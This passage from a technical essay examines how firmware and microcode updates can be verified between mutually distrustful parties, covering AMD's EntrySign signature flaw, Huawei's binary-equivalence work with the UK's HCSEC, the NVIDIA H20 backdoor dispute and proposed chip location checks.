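All chips that check the same patches need the same CMAC key, so an attacker has to extract it from only one. AMD made this easier by using the example key from NIST's published description of CMAC. Google found that key in an old Zen 1 processor, and AMD reused it until at least Zen 4. Solar Designer, commenting on the oss-security mailing list, considers the choice of key secondary. Any other fixed key would have led to the same result once extracted, while a code built on a sound hash function would have remained secure even with a published key.

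An attacker needs administrator rights on the host machine, outside any virtual machine, to load a forged patch. On most computers, someone with those rights is already in control. EntrySign therefore matters most when the administrator is not trusted, for example when a customer uses AMD's confidential virtual machines to keep data from a cloud company. Google published a demonstration patch that makes the random-number instruction always return 4 but also marks the result as invalid, so correctly written programs ignore it. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

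### Why the fix needs a new BIOS

AMD's fix is a microcode patch that replaces the CMAC with a secure hash function. But the flawed check is in read-only memory, and the patch is lost at every reset. After each start, the flawed check decides whether to accept the first patch, so AMD's patch has to load before an attacker can load a malicious one. AMD therefore delivers it through the BIOS, together with an update for its Secure Processor, a separate processor that makes sure the main cores have the new check before they try to load any patch.

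Each computer maker has to build AMD's code into its own BIOS and persuade customers to install it. AMD supplied the fix to makers under embargo in December 2024. In January 2025 Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, noticed that ASUS had mentioned it on the BIOS download page for one of its motherboards. The only public copy of the patch was inside that BIOS, and Ormandy wrote that he had never been allowed to see it before. AMD published its bulletin in February and added Zen 5 to the affected processors in April.

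AMD processors with an old BIOS can't verify patches in the new signature format, and trying to load one can cause an error. The Linux firmware collection now carries two patches for each type of processor, and Linux chooses the one that fits. Ubuntu describes the patches released on 27 October 2025 as the last ones compatible with machines that lack the BIOS fix. Those machines will presumably get no later microcode fixes until their owners update the BIOS.

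### Linux's list of allowed patches

Linux needed protection for the machines that were still waiting. Petkov (2025), in *x86/microcode/AMD*, a change he made to the kernel for AMD, added a list of SHA-256 digests of known patches. It works as an allow-list, in simplified form:

```
accept the patch if
    the processor already has the BIOS fix
 or list[patch revision] = SHA-256(patch)
```

The kernel refuses to load a patch if the list has no entry for its revision number or if the digest differs. A forged patch with the same CMAC and signature as a genuine one still has a different SHA-256 digest, so the kernel rejects it. The kernel decides whether a processor has the fix by comparing its current revision with a cut-off. For the server processor in Ubuntu's example, the cut-off is 0x0A0011DA, one below the first fixed revision.

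A later change extended the list to Zen 5. Petkov complained that "silly people" were extracting unreleased patches from BIOS files and passing them around, and the change stopped Linux from loading those.

The list covers one of several ways to load a patch.

| How the patch arrives | What checks it |
|---|---|
| The BIOS loads it at start-up | The processor's signature check |
| Linux's own loader | The signature check, plus the digest list if the BIOS fix is missing |
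| An administrator's program writes directly to the loading register | The processor's signature check |

An administrator can also turn the list off with a boot option, although the kernel then prints a warning and marks itself as running outside its specification. The list therefore helps protect an honest administrator from a malicious patch file, but it can't stop a dishonest cloud company, which can boot any kernel it chooses.

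Petkov's change comes from AMD, so the same company supplies the patches and the digests. But the kernel's source history is public, so AMD could not get a special patch past the list without making its digest public. That protection ends once the BIOS fix is in place. Petkov explains that later patches no longer need the digest check, so Linux then loads any patch that the processor's repaired signature check accepts.

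### What a log would have caught

EntrySign would have worked just as well even if AMD had entered the digest of every official patch in a public, witnessed log since the first Zen processor. The processor checks a patch's signature but not the log, so it would have loaded a forged patch that no log contained, and a monitor would have seen only genuine entries.

The owner could not have detected the forgery by querying the processor, either. Software can read the current patch's revision number, and Ubuntu tells administrators to compare it with AMD's table, but whoever writes a malicious patch can give it the revision number of a genuine one. Ordinary software cannot read the patch memory and hash its contents.

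AMD's confidential virtual machines can request a signed attestation report that includes version values for the microcode and the security firmware. AMD (2026) lists the values customers should expect for each fix. After EntrySign, customers can use these values to confirm that a server has the repaired check, which rejects forged patches. The values do not distinguish between two patches that AMD signed with the same number, so a special build for one customer would look normal. To match a report against a transparency log, a verifier would need the digest of the patch itself, measured before the patch takes effect.

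A correctly logged official patch can still be faulty. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52534* (2026) describes a missing bounds check in AMD's microcode that could let a malicious virtual machine write to its host's memory.

### Comparing copies today

An outside monitor could log microcode patches without source code or help from the processor makers. The same patch often appears in BIOS files from several board makers, the Linux firmware collection, distributions' packages and archives that enthusiasts maintain.

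1. Download BIOS files and packages from as many suppliers as possible.
2. Extract the individual patches, since their containers differ.
3. Record the processor model, revision number and SHA-256 digest of each patch in a witnessed log.
4. Look for two patches with the same model and revision but different digests.

Monitoring and logging microcode patches is a small job. Borrello and colleagues counted 453 Intel production patches in a well-known archive, and the patches' digests would fill less than 15 KB. Area41's *Toward Verifiable Microcode* (2026), a conference abstract, describes tools that already collect and parse AMD's patches, so a monitor for AMD would mainly need to add the comparison and the log.

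A patch found in only one maker's BIOS would be worth investigating, but it would not necessarily be malicious. The ASUS patch, for example, was genuine and had only appeared early. The comparison would miss a patch that somebody installed on one machine and never published. Linux could block such patches by requiring a log inclusion proof for every patch it loads, and maintainers would then no longer need to add new digests to the kernel. The BIOS would need the same rule because it loads its patch before Linux does.

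### What rebuilding would need

Nobody outside Intel and AMD can rebuild a patch. The makers would have to publish several things:

- the source of the patch, and the exact version of the tool that turns it into micro-operations;
- the format and meaning of the micro-operations, so that reviewers can judge what the source does;
- the microcode in read-only memory, because a patch can jump back into it.

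They would not have to publish the decryption secret. On Goldmont the signature covers the decrypted patch and its metadata, and the file contains the public key. A rebuilder could therefore take the metadata from Intel's file, add the rebuilt patch p, and run the processor's own check:

Verify(public key, SHA-256(metadata || p), signature)

If the check succeeds, Intel signed exactly the patch that the published source produces. Borrello and colleagues expect many of their findings to hold for other Intel designs, but nobody has confirmed this for current server processors.

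Outside researchers have had to work out the micro-operations themselves. Borrello and colleagues defined the meaning of 8,350 of them for Goldmont, using names in leaked Intel lists and running unclear ones to observe their effects. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, Kollenda (2025) used EntrySign to load test patches on unpatched AMD machines and observe the results. His group read the permanent microcode of a Zen 1 chip with an electron microscope and can translate single lines for Zen 1 and Zen 2, but much of the microcode remains unclear to them. The Area41 project has mapped the main regions of Zen 5 patches but leaves decryption to future work.

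The permanent microcode is the hardest part to check. On Goldmont it is 62 times the size of the patch memory, and a matching rebuild of a patch does not verify any of it. Publishing its source would not show which bytes a particular chip contains, and the same is true of a security chip's ROM.

Makers have commercial reasons to keep microcode secret, and encryption also makes it harder for attackers to find the flaw that a patch repairs. But the signature doesn't depend on that secrecy. Outsiders have been able to read Goldmont's updates for years but not forge them, while they could forge AMD's encrypted updates because the signature check was weak. Intel and AMD could publish unencrypted patches and a description of the micro-operations without weakening the signature, and reviewers could then read each change even if they couldn't rebuild it.

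## Checking firmware between parties that distrust each other

A customer who trusts Intel or NVIDIA can accept closed firmware. Other customers distrust the maker, or suspect that its government could give it orders. To them, the maker's signature, its reference values and the reviews it pays for are weak evidence, because they all come from the party under suspicion. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the equipment in British telephone networks, and responded by having people with British security clearance read Huawei's source code.

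### Huawei's source code in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff, 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. An Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on HCSEC's work each year. Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

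According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them.

Inspecting the source protected the networks only if the installed binaries were built from it. HCSEC first tried to show this in 2011 and could not because, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei's head office had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought and sending that to Banbury. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full source and build environments, and by the end of 2017 it had sent the code again.

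Complete source was not enough. When Huawei's developers examined four products from different product groups, they found that the build process was not repeatable. HCSEC then looked for the causes and found several:

- The virtual machines that ran the builds still contained source files and other debris from earlier builds.
- Some build environments held several copies of the same tool. Many tools were long out of support, and some compiled non-deterministically or changed their optimisation according to environment variables.
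- Components with apparently identical version numbers had significantly different contents.

The last fault is the most serious for a rebuilder, because a list of versions, like the one in Debian's .buildinfo files, would not have identified what went into the build. The other faults resemble those that Debian and coreboot had to fix. Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, called Huawei's security problems typical of the whole industry. He co-founded Cygnus, which made reproducible builds in the early 1990s.

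### What binary equivalence achieved

The NCSC asked for "binary equivalence", a looser standard than reproducibility. HCSEC had to be able to build a product from source and get a binary equivalent to Huawei's release, and any remaining differences had to be easy to explain. The pilot covered a broadband head end (the operator's end of customers' broadband lines) and 4G radio, mobile core and optical transmission products.

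The HCSEC Oversight Board reported the first success, the broadband head end, in 2018. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks did not have. A year later, the NCSC doubted the work was worth continuing until Huawei redesigned its build process from scratch.

Results improved after that. HCSEC verified eight product builds in 2019, and *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that eight met the NCSC's expectation in 2020. Huawei also promised equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in the UK from December 2020. But the NCSC had called the 2019 results a bespoke project and had no confidence that they would last, because Huawei's ordinary build process still did not produce them.

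Huawei also supplied different software to different customers. In 2019, HCSEC had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four British operators. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but HCSEC had no evidence of this and so could not benefit from analysis done abroad. If every operator normally gets its own build, a maliciously altered one doesn't stand out. A public log of releases would at least have shown whether anyone else had received the British versions.

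The *Huawei RAN NESAS Audit Report* (2020), from the mobile industry association GSMA, reviewed Huawei's procedures and marked the company compliant on automated builds and control of the build environment for its 4G and 5G base stations. HCSEC, by contrast, had tried to repeat the builds and found improvements only in specific products. Certifying a device maker's development process is therefore a poor substitute for rebuilding its firmware.

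In July 2020, the British government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027. The decision was based on the effects of US trade restrictions, not on binary equivalence. The restrictions forced Huawei to replace American components, and the redesigned products needed more hardware analysis than HCSEC was set up to do.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

China has raised a similar suspicion about an American chip. NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, to comply with US limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips and claims by American experts that the technology for locating NVIDIA's chips and shutting them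 down remotely was mature.

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s that let the authorities decrypt communications and turned out to have flaws.

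No public technical evidence for or against a backdoor has emerged since. Within weeks, according to press reports, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA was telling suppliers to stop work on it. In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA said in November it had stopped selling licensed H200s there. Trade policy on both sides seems to explain these changes better than anything engineers discovered.

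The techniques in the earlier sections could have settled parts of the dispute.

| Question | Evidence that could help | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firmware contain a tracking or shut-off function? | Source review by people China trusts, plus a rebuild that matches the shipped files | Functions in the boot ROM or the circuits, and flaws disguised as mistakes |
| Did one customer receive different firmware? | A witnessed log and the customers' own digests | Whether the firmware that all H20 owners share is harmless |
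| Which firmware is a particular GPU running? | The GPU's attestation report | Whether to believe a report that depends on NVIDIA's keys and reference values |
| Could a later update add a harmful function? | Chips that refuse unlogged updates | Functions that reviewers overlook in the source |

A transparency log would have been less useful for NVIDIA's H20 than for a product sold worldwide. NVIDIA made the H20 for one market, so if it wrote firmware specially for that chip, nobody elsewhere would have a copy to compare.

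Chinese operators could have checked for remote commands to the GPUs without NVIDIA's help. Such commands have to pass through the server, so an operator can look for them in its network traffic or disconnect it from the internet. A trigger hidden in ordinary data, such as a rare sequence of numbers in a model's input, would still get through. Even if NVIDIA had published everything, it could not have proved that the GPUs had no backdoor.

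### Location checks and operating licences

The US proposals that worried the Chinese regulator have moved forward. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, citing unnamed sources, writes that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December, so the act will probably be in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package.

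The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a version that gives makers 180 days to comply and the Commerce Department a year to study further measures, including tamper prevention and checks on what work a chip is doing. The department could make those measures compulsory later. The act accepts site inspections and sworn company statements as well as signals from the chip, so a maker could comply without changing its firmware.

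The signal method, often called a ping, is the hardest to evade, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one form, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds puts the chip within

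d ≤ 300,000 km/s × t / 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but not speed it up. The remaining attack is to extract the chip's key and use it to answer from a computer in Singapore.

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether adding location reporting to chips is feasible and secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location takes little work. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new function. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially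 infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't confirm his account.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that some AI cloud companies outside the US must use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, to verify their chips and locations for US government audits (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the server that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a service NVIDIA runs. Customers can inspect that program,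 but the GPU firmware that supplies its data remains closed.

None of this would let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed operating licences in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and argued that the licences would need neither secret monitoring nor backdoors.

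In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed adding an auditable "guarantee processor" to AI accelerators, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check how customers use the chip. The whole system would be open source so that rival states could examine it. Its rules could be updated, so the update process matters as much as the original code.

Open firmware can show an importing country that a location check does nothing except check location. It helps less with licences, because reviewers could confirm exactly how a chip behaves when its licence expires but couldn't make the exporting country renew it. For the importer, the exporter's power to refuse renewal is much the same as a kill switch.

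### Secret updates as a policy question

Even a maker with clean firmware can send one customer a harmful update later. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign system software, for that phone only, that would remove the limits on passcode guesses. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. That order was public, but a secret one could lead a maker to sign the same kind of software.

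Governments argue that an order aimed at a single suspect's device does not affect anyone else's security. Critics reply that other governments will demand the same service, and that people who fear updates will stop installing security fixes. davek points out that a government order, a rogue employee and a hacked supplier can all lead to the same altered update, so a system that hides updates ordered by governments also hides the others.

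If devices refuse unlogged software, a transparency log prevents government orders to alter firmware from staying secret, though it doesn't prohibit them. A country may decide that its police need the secrecy, and its citizens can argue about that. Foreign customers have no say in the maker's laws, so they have more reason to insist on evidence.

### A scheme for three parties

Suppose Acme makes AI accelerators in country X and sells them to data centres in country Y. X wants the chips to keep their location check, and Y wants them to have no hidden functions. X and Y each run a laboratory that rebuilds the firmware, and Acme, X and Y each run a witness.

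1. For each release, Acme gives the source, environment and build instructions to the laboratories in X and Y, which work on separate machines with toolchains they have built themselves.
2. Acme enters the product name, version and digest of the image m in a public log.
3. Each laboratory rebuilds m and, if its result matches, signs a statement that links the version to the digest.
4. The three witnesses check that the log has only grown and cosign its checkpoint.
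5. Acme sends customers the image with the log proof, the cosignatures and the two statements.

The chip then applies this rule:

```
accept m if
    Acme's signature on SHA-256(m) is valid
and the version is not below the stored minimum
and the log contains this product, version and SHA-256(m)
and Acme, X and Y have all cosigned the checkpoint
and X and Y have both signed rebuild statements for SHA-256(m)
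```

The chip has to require signatures from all three witnesses. If it required only two, Acme and X could cosign a private version of the log. With all three required, Y's own witness is enough to protect Y.

Now suppose X secretly orders Acme to send an altered image, m′, to one research institute in Y.

| Attempt | Log and witnesses only | With rebuild statements as well |
|---|---|---|
| Send m′ without logging it | Chip refuses | Chip refuses |
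| Log m′ in a private version of the log | Chip refuses, because Y's witness won't sign both versions | Chip refuses |
| Log m′ publicly but withhold its source | Chip installs m′, and Y finds an entry it can't rebuild | Chip refuses |
| Put the function in the source of the normal release | Chip installs it, and Y's reviewers can read the function | Same |
| Change a stored setting and leave the firmware alone | Not covered | Not covered |
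| Give the institute's chips a different boot ROM | Not covered | Not covered |

The rebuild statements matter most in the third row. Without them, the institute may install m′ minutes after Acme logs it, before anyone in Y can react. Requiring them forces X to put its function into source that Y's laboratory receives. X could make the code act on only one serial number, but a reviewer who noticed this would find it suspicious. X would do better to add a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, which the scheme would not stop.

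Acme can deal with the fifth row by making the chip treat important settings as updates, with their own log entries. The rules also protect X, since Y can't remove the location check without Acme's signature and X's rebuild statement.

### Objections

Acme may refuse to show its source code to a foreign government, which might pass it to a local competitor. Huawei accepted that risk in Britain, and its head office approved the building that HCSEC moved into in 2018 to hold all of Huawei's source code. NVIDIA has far less reason to accept such a risk in China, where Huawei makes competing AI chips, and US export law might not allow NVIDIA to share its code there. Acme could limit the disclosure to the code that starts the chip, checks updates and enforces the location rule. It could also use a laboratory in a third country, or an attested build of source code that an auditor accepted by both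 sides has read. Each option gives Y weaker evidence than its own rebuild would.

Access to source code also helps an inspector who wants to attack the product. HCSEC normally reported flaws to Huawei, the NCSC and the affected operators at the same time, but it could delay giving Huawei the details of a flaw of national significance, and it did so in 2019. Britain wanted time to protect its networks, but a less friendly laboratory could keep such a flaw for its spies. Withholding source code is a limited defence, since researchers found the EntrySign flaw in AMD's processors without it. In the three-party scheme, both laboratories have the same code, so a state that hides a flaw has to assume that the other state may have found it too. Both states therefore have an incentive to get it fixed, at least if their own data centres use the chip.

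Emergency patches are a harder problem because each state can veto them. Y's laboratory might be closed for a holiday, or X might withhold its signature during a trade dispute and leave every chip in Y with a known flaw. A rebuild can take hours, whereas a careful source review takes weeks, so the chip should require only the rebuild, and the review can follow later. Acme could also let a data centre's administrator install an urgent image that has a log entry and all three cosignatures but lacks a rebuild statement. The administrator would then knowingly accept the risk in the third row of the table. If a witness also refuses to sign, the chips get no update, and any exception would make a private log possible again.

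Finally, the chip may not match its published design. Y could pick chips at random from each shipment and have a laboratory cut them open. If a share p of the chips has been altered and the laboratory can recognise the alteration, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of s chips is

1 − (1 − p)^s

If one chip in ten is altered, a sample of 50 will reveal it 99.5% of the time. If Acme altered a single chip in a shipment of 10,000, the same sample would have a 0.5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread tampering but unlikely to catch tampering aimed at one customer. To guard against targeted tampering, Y can have all the chips delivered to one warehouse and distribute them at random, so that Acme doesn't know which chip the institute will get.
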